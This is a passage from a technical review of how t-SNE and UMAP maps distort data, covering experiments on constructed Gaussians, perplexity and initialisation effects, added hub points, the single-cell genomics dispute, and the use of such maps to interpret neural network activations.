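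Snoeck and colleagues consider random graphs with $k$ planted clusters, in which points are more likely to be neighbours within a cluster than across clusters. For $\alpha$ up to 1, the bound falls from the order of $\log n$ towards that of $\log k$ as the clusters become more distinct. If $\alpha$ is above 1, so that the map has to separate neighbours from other pairs with a margin, the bound stays of order $\log n$ even when all points within a cluster are neighbours. This is because two members of the same cluster can have different neighbours outside it, and a faithful map has to show the difference.

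The authors note that this does not contradict Arora's guarantee, because a map can show each cluster as a separate clump and still be wrong about which points are next to each other. For interpretability, the distinction matters most when researchers zoom in. A map may correctly separate prompts about chemistry from prompts about law, but the closeness of two chemistry prompts on the map is weak evidence of their distance in activation space.

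## Experiments on constructed data: perplexity, initialisation and added points

The proofs establish that t-SNE maps can mislead, but not how readily this happens with ordinary settings. Constructed data provide the cleanest test because their groups are known in advance. With real activations, nobody knows beforehand which groups exist, so nobody can tell for certain whether a group on the map is false. But if all the points come from a single Gaussian, there is only one group, and a map that shows ten is wrong. Gaussians are far simpler than activations, however. These tests can reveal errors that t-SNE can make, but a correct map of two round clouds is little evidence that a map of a language model's activations is also correct.

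### Clumps in random noise

Many of the standard examples come from *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, in which Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on small artificial datasets, usually for 5,000 steps and at several perplexities between 2 and 100. One dataset was pure noise, made up of 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The map shows what look like dramatic clusters at perplexity 2, but at perplexity 30 the points cover it almost evenly.

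The clumps come from the perplexity search, which magnifies small differences in distance, as it did for the nearly equidistant points in the previous section. Two points in this dataset are typically about 14 units apart, and by a rough calculation a point's nearest neighbour is only about a fifth closer. At perplexity 2, a few neighbours still receive almost all of a point's affinity. On the map, those few points attract it while nearly 500 repel it. Small sets of points that happen to be each other's nearest neighbours contract, and the repulsion opens gaps around them. The members of a clump are slightly closer to one another than to the rest, but no gap surrounds them in the data. At perplexity 30, each point shares neighbours with so many others that no small set separates from the rest.

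The even spread at perplexity 30 doesn't look like a Gaussian either, since most people expect one to be dense in the middle. Wattenberg and colleagues argue that this even spread is more accurate than any linear projection. In 100 dimensions, nearly every point of this Gaussian lies about 10 units from the centre, so the data resemble a hollow sphere more than a cloud.

t-SNE can also produce meaningless clumps from data with real structure. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped a long, thin cloud in 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis, 1/2 along the second, 1/3 along the third and so on. The map shows the elongated shape at high perplexities but breaks it into clumps at low ones.

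Colouring the points by an attribute gives an interpretability researcher some protection against this error, because the values of an attribute unrelated to the activations will be mixed within each clump. The protection is weak for tiny clumps. If the attribute has two equally common values, one in eight clumps of four points will have a single colour by chance. The researcher has no protection if they find unlabelled groups on a map and then read the prompts in each to find a description that fits.

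### The size of groups and the distances between them

Wattenberg and colleagues also mapped two groups drawn from Gaussians in the plane, one with ten times the spread of the other. On the t-SNE maps they are about the same size. This happens because the widths $\sigma_i$ adapt to each group's spread, which makes the affinities within the two groups similar. Lack of room cannot explain the error, since the data were already two-dimensional. The size of a group on the map is therefore no guide to its spread in activation space. Refusals may form a smaller patch than compliant answers simply because there are fewer of them, even if they are no more alike.

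A related test put one group inside another. Each group had 75 points in 50 dimensions, and the two shared a centre, but one was 50 times tighter. At perplexity 30, the map correctly showed the tight group surrounded by the other, though it greatly enlarged the tight one. At perplexity 50, the outer points formed a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure in the data.

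To test whether t-SNE preserves distances between clusters, Wattenberg and colleagues placed three groups so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per group, the map at perplexity 50 reproduced the spacing well. At lower perplexities, the groups looked equally far apart. At 100, the spacing was right, but one group was much too small. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. They concluded that the distances between well-separated clusters on a t-SNE map may mean nothing.

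The number of points per group explains this pattern. A point in a group of 50 has 49 other points in its group, so the group can supply a perplexity of at most 49. At settings well below that, the algorithm finds enough neighbours inside the group, and the affinities to both other groups stay close to zero. The map then contains no information about which of the two is nearer. At perplexity 50, the Gaussian has to widen until it reaches outside the group. The nearer group then receives much more affinity than the far one, and the spacing appears. In a group of 200, the other 199 points can easily supply a perplexity of 100, the highest value in the experiment.

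If this is right, a higher perplexity should recover the spacing of the larger groups, and it does when the experiment is repeated with 200 points per group and a perplexity of 200. This re-run started from PCA positions, which already have the correct spacing when the data are two-dimensional. But the starting positions can't be the whole reason it worked, because the same start did not preserve the spacing at low perplexities.

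The original failure therefore came from the range of perplexities, not from a limit of t-SNE. The warning about distances still holds for most published maps, because the perplexity has to be about as large as the number of points in each group, and researchers seldom choose one that large. A class of 2,000 prompts would need a perplexity of about 2,000, which is 40 times the top of the typical range. A program that keeps three neighbours per unit of perplexity would then have to keep 6,000 neighbours for each point. Researchers also seldom know the size of the groups in advance, and if the sizes differ, no single perplexity suits them all.

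High perplexity has its own drawback, as the shrunken group at perplexity 100 shows. In the re-run, the isolated group shrank. The Gaussians of its points must be wide enough to reach the distant groups, and at that width all the points in the group are practically at distance zero from each other, so the group contracts. The map can't compensate, because every point on the plane has the same t-distribution, with no individual width. A variant of the algorithm supports this explanation. It uses Gaussians on the plane, gives each point the width it had in the data and doesn't average the affinities. This variant reproduces both the sizes and the spacing at almost any perplexity, but it works so well only because the data are effectively two-dimensional, so it isn't a general remedy.

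A larger experiment shows the same dependence on group size. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, sampled 15,500 points from 15 Gaussians in 50 dimensions. The groups belong to three families of five, with 100, 1,000 and 2,000 points per group, and only the groups of 2,000 overlap. At perplexity 30 and from a random start, t-SNE correctly showed ten isolated groups and five partly overlapping ones, but it placed the isolated groups without regard to family. Raising the perplexity to 155, or 1% of the dataset, drew the five groups of 100 together. This fits the explanation above, since a perplexity of 155 requires more neighbours than the 99 a point has within a group of 100, but fewer than the 999 it has within a group of 1,000.

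Kobak and Berens also measured how much of the data's structure the maps preserved. On the default map, only 13% of a point's ten nearest neighbours were also its ten nearest neighbours in the data, even though the map showed all 15 groups. The map preserved 23% of each group centre's four nearest centres. A plot of the first two PCA directions preserved practically none of the points' nearest neighbours but all of the centres' nearest neighbours, and it showed the three families but not the groups within them. The rank correlation between distances in the data and distances in the picture was 0.51 for t-SNE and 0.85 for PCA.

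### Overlapping groups drawn apart

Most of these examples use groups that are either clearly separate or absent. Attributes such as harmfulness probably have many borderline cases, so it matters how t-SNE treats overlapping groups. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians in the plane and ran t-SNE at perplexities of 5 and 50. They found that at low perplexity the map broke into many small pieces, much as in the noise experiment. t-SNE also moved points from the overlap to the edges of the two clusters, which made the clusters tighter and more distinct than they are in the data.

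To find the cause, they kept a finished map fixed and added one new point. They moved this point in the data along a straight line from the centre of one Gaussian to the centre of the other, and at several stages computed the map position that gave it the lowest loss. The best position jumped from one cluster to the other, whereas under a continuous projection it would have moved gradually. An input halfway between the groups therefore has no place halfway between the clusters, and the map shows it as a member of one or the other. PCA doesn't have this problem, because a small movement in the data always produces a small movement in a linear projection.

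The two groups do exist, so this is more a false impression of certainty than a false cluster. A map of prompts could show harmful and harmless requests as two separate islands even if the model's activations change gradually from one to the other. The gap would then not be evidence of a sharp boundary in the activations. Liu and colleagues turn the jumps into scores that flag unreliable points and help to choose a perplexity.

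### Starting positions and stopping too early

Wattenberg and colleagues used a trefoil knot, a closed loop tied in three dimensions, to show the effect of random starting positions. Each point on the loop has neighbours on either side, so a map that keeps neighbours together should be a ring. In five runs at perplexity 2, t-SNE produced a ring twice and a broken loop three times, with the breaks in different places. Five runs at perplexity 50 gave the same map apart from rotations and reflections.

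At perplexity 2, only adjacent points on the loop attract each other. If the random start leaves two neighbouring stretches on opposite sides of the map, very little attraction acts across the break, and the points in between push the ends apart. Gradient descent then settles in a local minimum. A higher perplexity extends the attraction further along the loop, so it can pull the stretches together more easily.

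A higher perplexity is not always enough to preserve the overall shape when there are many points. In *Initialization Is Critical for Preserving Global Data Structure in Both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman sampled 7,000 points from a circle, with noise of a thousandth of the radius, and changed only the initialisation from the default settings. From random positions, t-SNE produced a knotted curve, and UMAP produced a tangle with several tears. The 90 neighbours that t-SNE keeps for each point by default cover less than 5 degrees of this circle, so the attraction between neighbours has almost no influence on the overall shape. Both methods produced a circle when t-SNE started from PCA, which already showed the circle correctly, and UMAP started from its usual layout based on the neighbour graph.

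Becht and colleagues had found that UMAP preserved large-scale structure better than t-SNE and was more consistent between runs, but their comparison used a random start only for t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman repeated the analysis with both kinds of start for both methods. Each dataset contained between 320,000 and 820,000 real cells, with no known answer to compare the maps with, so they used two other measures. The first is the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. The second, for repeatability, is the correlation between the points' coordinates on the full map and on maps of random subsamples of 200,000. Each dataset is named after the first author of the study it comes from.

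| Method and start | Distances: Samusik | Distances: Wong | Distances: Han | Repeatability: Samusik | Repeatability: Wong | Repeatability: Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| UMAP, neighbour graph | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

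Initialisation matters far more here than the choice of method. The figures for random initialisation somewhat understate repeatability, because the measure allows for mirror images along the axes but not for rotations, and a random start can produce the same map at a different angle. But randomly rotating an otherwise identical round map would lower the average correlation only to about 0.64. The values in the table are between 0.06 and 0.33, so the maps must have differed in more than their angle.

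Stopping t-SNE too early can also distort the map. Wattenberg and colleagues interrupted it after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps on two well-separated groups at perplexity 30. The groups looked like lines or single points, although the data contained no such shapes. The researchers recommend running t-SNE until the map stops changing and treating strangely pinched shapes as a sign of an unfinished run. No fixed number of steps is safe for all data. The 5,000 steps they used don't transfer directly to other programs, because their learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) was only 10.

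An unfinished run can also create false clusters in very large datasets, where the problem is less obvious. According to Kobak and Berens, the old default learning rate of 200 is too low for datasets well above 100,000 points, and the map can break continuous clusters into several parts. Setting the learning rate to the number of points divided by 12 usually lets t-SNE finish within the default 1,000 steps. For a million points, the rate would be about 83,000.

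### Repeatable maps can still be wrong

Current software reflects some of these findings. *TSNE* in scikit-learn, a Python library, has started from PCA by default since version 1.2, and it now adapts the learning rate to the number of points. The defaults in an older edition of its manual, *sklearn.manifold.TSNE*, were a random start and a fixed learning rate of 200. openTSNE's *sklearn* interface also starts from PCA by default, but NVIDIA's *TSNE*, a version for graphics processors, still starts at random. All three have a default perplexity of 30. According to NVIDIA's manual, though, its default mode tunes the perplexity to the size of the dataset, so the program may not use the value a user sets. Readers can't tell what "default settings" means in a paper unless it also gives the program and version.

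Fixing the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, makes t-SNE produce the same map every time. So does starting from PCA, which involves no random positions. Neither method makes the map more likely to be right in every respect.

A fixed seed repeats one arbitrary start. If Wattenberg and colleagues had fixed the seed for the trefoil knot at perplexity 2, they could have obtained the same broken loop five times and taken the break for a property of the data. In the experiment with 15 Gaussians, the positions of the isolated groups depended mostly on the seed, so fixing it would have made those positions reproducible but no more meaningful.

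A PCA start is better justified, because it bases the broad layout on the data. In Kobak and Berens's experiment, it markedly improved the large-scale scores without harming the preservation of nearest neighbours. But it leaves out any structure that the first two PCA directions miss. Kobak and Berens describe how this can misplace a small, isolated group. Such a group has too few points to contribute much to the variance, so PCA may not separate it from the rest. If the perplexity is also larger than the group, its members have affinity for unrelated points, which can pull the group into the middle of the map. In a mouse retina dataset, Kobak and Berens saw rare but very distinct cell types end up there.

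The start also doesn't change the affinities. At perplexity 2, each point in random noise still has a few strong affinities, so the noise will still form clumps, and a PCA start would only put them in the same place each time. With a PCA start, t-SNE at perplexity 5 still broke the straight line described in the previous section into pieces. A repeatable map can also be inaccurate. On the Han data in the table, t-SNE with a PCA start scored 0.92 for repeatability but only 0.28 for distances.

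Running t-SNE with several random seeds is still useful, because a feature that changes between runs probably comes from the initialisation. A feature that stays the same may come from the data or from the way t-SNE processes them. NVIDIA's manual suggests comparing several seeds and choosing the best configuration, which is risky if the map will be used as evidence. A researcher who chooses the map with the clearest groups is selecting for the conclusion they want. Choosing the map with the lowest loss isn't safe either, as the broken line showed.

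### One added point can hide two clusters

In most of the experiments so far, t-SNE shows structure that isn't in the data. Bergam and colleagues found that it can also hide real clusters, and that adding a single point can be enough to cause this. They sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the dataset and ran t-SNE again, the two clusters disappeared from the map, though a PCA plot still showed them. The same thing happened with datasets of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

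In two dimensions this would be surprising, because the mean of two separate groups lies in the gap between them, far from both. In 2,000 dimensions, the mean is close to everything. Suppose each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. A typical point then lies about $\sqrt{2000}$, or 45, from the centre of its own group, and two points of the same group are about $\sqrt{4000}$, or 63, apart. If the centres of the two groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the distance from a typical point to the mean of the whole dataset is about

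$$\sqrt{2000 + \Delta^2/4}$$

As long as $\Delta$ is below roughly 80, the added point is the nearest neighbour of all 400 others. Bergam and colleagues call such a point a hub in their conference slides and describe it as gluing the clusters together.

The hub also takes a large share of each point's affinity. Say that a point gives a share $p$ to the hub and divides the rest equally among $m$ others. The definition of perplexity then requires

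$$\log_2(\text{perplexity}) = h(p) + (1-p)\log_2 m$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a choice between the hub and everything else. Equal division is a reasonable approximation here, because the others are all at nearly the same distance. At perplexity 30, a program that keeps 90 neighbours has $m = 89$, and the equation gives a share of about 39% for the hub. Without the hub, that affinity would have gone mostly to members of the point's own group and helped to hold the group together.

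Lower perplexity makes this worse, because it concentrates each point's affinity on a few neighbours, and the hub is the closest of them. The hub's share rises to about 64% at perplexity 5, with 15 neighbours, and to 100% at perplexity 1. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at perplexity 1, adding the mean as an extra point can make clustered and unclustered data indistinguishable to t-SNE. In one of their two datasets, all points are equally far apart, so there are no clusters and the silhouette score is 0. The other has two equal groups, with a squared distance of 1 within each group and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.42. After the mean is added to each dataset, every original point has all its affinity with the mean, so the two datasets have identical affinities and the same possible maps. Nobody would choose a perplexity of 1, but the experiment with 400 points shows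 that the effect persists at ordinary settings.

t-SNE is usually stable when one ordinary point is added or removed. Liu and colleagues deleted single points from four datasets and measured how far the rest of the map moved, relative to its overall size. For a mixture of two Gaussians, the average change was 6.8% with 1,000 points and 3.4% with 5,000. The other three datasets, two of them real, gave similar results, with changes of at most 7.4%. The hub is an exception, but someone has to add it, either deliberately or by accident, for example by including the mean activation in the dataset as a reference point before running t-SNE. It is safer to leave such points out of the computation and mark them on the finished map.

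### Added points among news articles

Real data might lack the geometry that makes a hub effective, so Bergam and colleagues also tried the attack on text. They took the same RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles as in their outlier test, with 1,024 numbers per article, and added 220 points, about 10% of the dataset. They first divided the articles into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, ignoring the topics. They then made each new point by averaging the centre of one group with ten randomly chosen articles. The new points therefore lie in the interior of the data and connect articles on different topics.

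Adding the 220 points halved the map's silhouette score, which Bergam and colleagues computed for the original articles only, using the five topics as the groups. The topics were still as distinct in the original space as before. By contrast, the five clusters had remained in the map when 1,100 distant outliers were added. The effect depends on whether the added points become close neighbours of points in different groups, not on how many are added.

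The experiment shows what an adversary could do. The added points are averages of vectors, and there may be no article that would make RoBERTa produce them. The experiment doesn't measure how often hubs occur naturally among activations. It does show that a map without visible groups is poor evidence that activation space has none. If a researcher colours a map by truthfulness and sees the colours mixed, the model may still represent truthfulness in clusters that the map hides.

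With 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, adding a single hub disrupted UMAP's map less than t-SNE's, although adding several points changed the shape of UMAP's clusters considerably. This may be partly because UMAP limits the weight of any one neighbour. No connection can have a weight above 1, and with the default of 15 neighbours, the weights from each point add up to $\log_2 15$, or about 3.9, so a hub can take only about a quarter of the total. However, when all points are nearly the same distance apart, tiny changes to the distances alter UMAP's maps as drastically as t-SNE's. UMAP also hides distant outliers, and tends to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge.

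## Distortion measured on real datasets

Constructed datasets show which errors t-SNE can make, but not how large those errors are in real data. Researchers have also measured distortion on real datasets. They chose the datasets themselves, some because t-SNE had failed on them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often t-SNE fails. But they do show how much a map can distort the data at ordinary settings.

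### Clusters that t-SNE failed to show

In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander present five datasets whose clusters t-SNE left hidden. None of the five was designed to be difficult for t-SNE, though HIGGS comes from a physics simulation.

| Dataset | Contents | Points | Numbers per point | t-SNE map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHUTTLE | Benchmark data in seven classes | 58,000 | 9 | Diamond full of small groups |
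| IJCNN | Competition data from ten engines | 126,701 | 22 | Diamond full of small groups |
| TOMORADAR | Radar profiles of forests | 120,024 | 8,192 | Diamond full of small groups |
| FLOW-CYTOMETRY | Measurements of single cells | 1,000,000 | 17 | Nearly a single ball |
| HIGGS | Simulated particle data | 11,000,000 | 28 | Shapeless tangle |

Yang, Chen and Corander define clusters by affinities, not distances. They call a dataset clusterable if its points can form groups in which high affinities are much more common within groups than between them. To check whether the datasets were clusterable, they sorted the points by group and plotted the affinities as a grid with one row and one column per point. In all five datasets, the high affinities formed blocks along the diagonal. The affinities therefore contained information about the groups that t-SNE didn't display.

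This definition doesn't require a gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 evenly spaced points lie on a line, each linked to the five nearest points on either side. Cutting the line in the middle breaks only 15 of nearly 5,000 links, so the two halves form almost perfect blocks with no gap between them. If some groups in the five datasets are like this, a map that shows no gap between them isn't wrong.

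Yang, Chen and Corander tried to improve the t-SNE maps of the three smallest datasets. They varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and raised the degrees of freedom of the t-distribution from 1 to as high as 15, which brings its tails closer to a Gaussian's. They also tried two other optimisation algorithms. None of these changes made the major clusters visible. One of the algorithms reached the lowest loss on all three datasets, but its maps were no clearer. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, although its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. The researchers conclude that the problem is the t-SNE loss itself rather than a failure to minimise it.

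Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared t-SNE with their own method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, in a paper of the same name. Of their six test datasets, only the handwritten digits gave a t-SNE map that they considered a success, and only barely, because many points lay scattered between the clusters. Their method weakens repulsion as neighbours come together on the map, and they report that t-SNE can't achieve the same effect by keeping its exaggeration on until the end.

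The size of the groups may explain some of the failures. SHUTTLE has 58,000 points in seven classes, and the perplexity never exceeded 150. At such settings t-SNE can break large groups into many small ones. The maps of the two largest datasets may instead be unfinished. By Kobak and Berens's rule, the 11 million points of HIGGS need a learning rate of about 917,000. Yang, Chen and Corander ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the default, but they don't mention raising the learning rate.

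They also object to the proofs that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem requires a minimum affinity between any two points of a cluster. At perplexity 30, 83% to 91% of the pairs within clusters fell below this minimum in the three smallest datasets. None of the datasets they checked met all of Arora's conditions either. But 65% of the pairs in the handwritten digits also fell below the minimum, yet t-SNE shows those clusters fairly well. A violation means the theorem doesn't apply, but it is weak evidence that the map will fail.

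### The dispute over single-cell maps

The most detailed measurements come from single-cell biology, where each data point is a cell and each coordinate is the activity of one gene. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared t-SNE and UMAP maps with the original gene space, mostly for mouse cells. They concluded that the maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

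Chari and Pachter first listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in gene space and on the map. They compared the lists by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7, the distance at which two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. Some of this loss came from PCA, which reduced the data to 50 dimensions before t-SNE and retained neighbours about as poorly. But when they compared the maps with the PCA space, the average was above 0.8, which corresponds to at most 10 shared neighbours.

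The maps also distorted larger structure. For each cell type, they ranked the other types by average distance. The correlation between the rankings on the map and in gene space was at most 0.4, and some rankings were reversed. They also found over 2.5 million small sets of cells in which all the cells were about equally far apart. The cells were close together in some sets and far apart in others, but a UMAP map spread both kinds out in the same way. In sets like these, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times as high on the maps as in the original data.

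Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions. Chari and Pachter cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma as showing that 10,000 cells need at least 1,842 dimensions to keep all distances accurate to within 20%. This figure is for arbitrary data, but points that lie close to a plane need only two dimensions.

Their test of mixing is the closest to what interpretability researchers do with coloured maps. They took cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, and measured what fraction of each cell's neighbours came from the same condition. After one kind of preprocessing, the two conditions were well mixed in gene space but less mixed on a UMAP map. After another, populations that were completely unmixed in gene space appeared well mixed on the map. If the colours had stood for true and false statements, the first map would have exaggerated the difference between them and the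 second would have hidden it.

The best-known part of the paper is a map in the shape of an elephant. Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any chosen outline while preserving some of the distances between them. They scored the elephant, t-SNE and UMAP maps on how well each preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as the other two on distances between types and better on spread. They took this as evidence that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary.

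Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE isn't designed to preserve. In their view, biologists more often want to know which cells are neighbours and whether cell types form visible groups, so they added four measures:

- **Neighbour accuracy** is how often a cell's neighbours on the map belong to its own type. t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90% on all three datasets, while the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA plot scored below 62%.
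- **Neighbour recall** is the share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in gene space that remain among its ten nearest on the map. t-SNE and UMAP scored above 15%, and the other two below 5%.
- **The silhouette score** for the cell types on the map was more than 0.3 higher for t-SNE and UMAP than for the other two.
- **Adjusted mutual information** measures how well clusters found on the map match the cell types. t-SNE and UMAP led by more than 0.25.

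This convincingly answers the elephant argument. If four other measures can distinguish a t-SNE map from an elephant, the original two failed to detect a real difference. However, Lause and colleagues deliberately respond only to that argument and do not address the other measurements.

Both sides found that most of a cell's exact neighbours are lost in the map. In the reply, no method had a neighbour recall above 40%. Lause and colleagues argue that the cells that replace the lost neighbours are usually nearby in gene space and of the same type, which matters more to a biologist than exactly which cells they are. Chari and Pachter argue that when a map changes both neighbours and distances, users cannot tell which of its features are real.

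Chari and Pachter found that predicting a cell's type from its neighbours was consistently worse on two-dimensional maps than in higher-dimensional representations, whereas Lause and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP did about as well as gene space or better. The two groups used largely different datasets and different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10), so their results don't directly contradict each other.

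The silhouette scores are harder to interpret. They were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in gene space. Lause and colleagues suggest this is because distances become less informative in many dimensions, so preserving them may not even be desirable. But groups that look more separate on the map than they are in gene space also fit Bergam and colleagues' description of exaggerated clusters. The extra separation makes the map easier to read for a biologist who already knows the cell types, but it can make weak evidence look strong to a researcher trying to find out whether two groups are separate at all.

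These comparisons may also be circular. The cell types in these datasets came from clustering, and Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same nearest-neighbour graph for both the clustering and the map, so some agreement between the two is expected. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating cells whose true types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. The simulation contained distinct types from the start, so it tested whether the methods find real groups, not whether they invent false ones.

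### Continuous variation drawn as separate groups

Real data that vary gradually are a better test for false clusters. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) used genetic data from Puerto Ricans and African Americans, two populations with varying proportions of European and West African ancestry. He included British, Spanish and Yoruba people to represent the ancestral populations. UMAP split the American participants into two clusters that a reader could easily label Hispanic and Black, although each cluster contained some people from the other group. On a PCA plot, the same people spread out between the European and West African groups with no clear gap.

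The PCA plot alone doesn't prove there is no gap, but Irizarry's interpretation is more plausible because the spread matches the known history of mixed ancestry. He also showed that UMAP could split 100 random points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, with a different result on each run.

His examples use UMAP, but t-SNE makes similar errors. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 3,450 human genotypes with both methods and warn that a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two, much like the point that Liu and colleagues moved between two overlapping groups. They also mapped about 20,000 cells from lab-grown brain tissue, sampled at ages from 0 to 120 days. The cells develop continuously, and two methods designed for such data showed this, but UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters. *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension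 reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* (2022) reports that both methods also split connected parts of a three-dimensional mammoth model into false clusters.

### Where the dispute stands

De Bodt and colleagues' 2025 review has 21 authors, including Kobak, who co-wrote the reply to Chari and Pachter, and McInnes, who co-invented UMAP. It therefore represents the defenders' view more than a neutral one. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using the maps to explore data, find errors and suggest hypotheses, but advise researchers to test every hypothesis by other means. They also advise against running further analyses, such as clustering, on the positions in a two-dimensional map. Lause and colleagues give much the same advice.

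Critics and defenders still disagree about whether a map is a good place to start exploring data. Chari and Pachter argue that users need to know the structure of the data before they can tell which parts of a map to trust, which defeats the purpose of exploration. Defenders reply that a map can reveal something nobody thought to look for, such as the unexpected cluster of retracted papers that De Bodt and colleagues mention finding in a map of research abstracts. Neither side supports using a map as the only evidence that groups exist, which is what an interpretability paper does when it relies on a coloured map alone.

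The review leaves open how accurate a map has to be. It notes that the best achievable score for a dataset is usually unknown, so a score can rank two maps but not show that either is good enough. It also calls for better ways to confirm that clusters on a map exist in the original data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, a 2026 paper on software for finding distortions, still describes nonlinear embedding methods as controversial in biology.

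### From cells to activations

The dataset in the review that most resembles activations consists of 485,859 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia. A language model turned each paragraph into a list of 768 numbers. De Bodt and colleagues compared several methods on these paragraphs, the genotypes and two sets of cells. For each map, they calculated the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map preserved and the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is designed to preserve all distances.

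| Dataset | Neighbours: t-SNE | Neighbours: UMAP | Neighbours: PCA | Distances: t-SNE | Distances: UMAP | Distances: PCA | Distances: MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Lab-grown brain tissue | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Human genotypes | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

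t-SNE preserved the most neighbours in every dataset. For the Wikipedia paragraphs it kept about a quarter, which is far above chance among nearly half a million points but still means that most were lost. The scores for cells may look better partly because the researchers had already reduced those data to 50 dimensions and compared the maps with that reduced version. PCA did much worse on the paragraphs than on the cells. Its first two directions covered only 6.6% of the variance in the paragraphs, compared with nearly half in the reduced cell data. A PCA plot is therefore a weaker check on a t-SNE map of text than the cell results suggest.

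The t-SNE map of Wikipedia showed clusters for recognisable topics, such as individual countries. This is encouraging, but a language model named the topics by labelling clusters on the UMAP map, so the names aren't an independent test. The model that produced the vectors also received the article's title with each paragraph, so paragraphs from the same article may have been close together partly because they shared a title. Maps of prompts built from a common template could have the same problem.

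These vectors also differ from the activations that interpretability researchers usually study. Developers train embedding models to give similar texts similar vectors. A chat model's hidden states serve to predict the next token, so they may not form topic clusters to the same extent.

The percentages from cell data don't apply to activations. Gene measurements contain random noise, which gives biologists a reason to distrust the original distances. A network computes the same activations each time it receives the same input, apart from rounding, so there is less reason to distrust the distances between them. But differences in wording can still hide an attribute much as noise does. Interpretability datasets are also often much smaller, and Chari and Pachter found that maps generally preserved neighbours better in smaller datasets.

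Labels in interpretability usually avoid the circularity of cell types that come from clustering, because researchers assign an attribute to each input before they compute any activations. But biologists can check a suspected cell type against genes known to be active in it. Interpretability researchers who find an unexpected group of activations usually have no such list of markers.

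## t-SNE maps of neural network activations put to the test

Interpretability researchers can check a t-SNE map against the network's accuracy, a probe trained on the same activations, or the inputs that produced the points. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents t-SNE as a way to find out whether a network's internal representation separates the classes it has learned to recognise. In the book's example, each point represents a list of 16 numbers that the network passes straight to its classifier, so the classifier's accuracy measures the same separation that the map is supposed to show.

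### Judging a network by its map

Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, tested whether people can judge a network's accuracy from a map of its activations. People commonly reason that if a network has learned to distinguish its inputs, those inputs will appear in different parts of the map. Draganov and Dohn found this reasoning in 45 articles. They trained VGG11, an image network, on handwritten digits with a low learning rate. At four points during training, they made t-SNE and UMAP maps of the activations in its last convolutional layer (a layer that detects local patterns). The network's accuracy was above 90% at three of these points and about 70% at the other. They then asked colleagues to pick out the maps of the less accurate network, and about half chose correctly.

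The colleagues did better than the 25% expected from guessing blindly among four options, but Draganov and Dohn don't report how many people they asked. If ten people guessed blindly, at least five would be right about 8% of the time. With twenty people, at least ten would be right only about 1.4% of the time. The result could therefore be luck, or the maps could contain a faint signal. Asking more colleagues would not show whether the result holds for other networks, because everyone judged maps from a single training run.

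But half of the colleagues missed a large difference. The network misclassified more than a quarter of the digits at its worst moment and fewer than a tenth at the other three.

The images may explain why the maps were so hard to tell apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton's map of handwritten digits, made from the pixels without a network, separated the ten digits almost perfectly. A partly trained network could produce similar clusters just by preserving differences already in the images. A map of the raw pixels, or of the same network before training, would show how much of the separation came from training.

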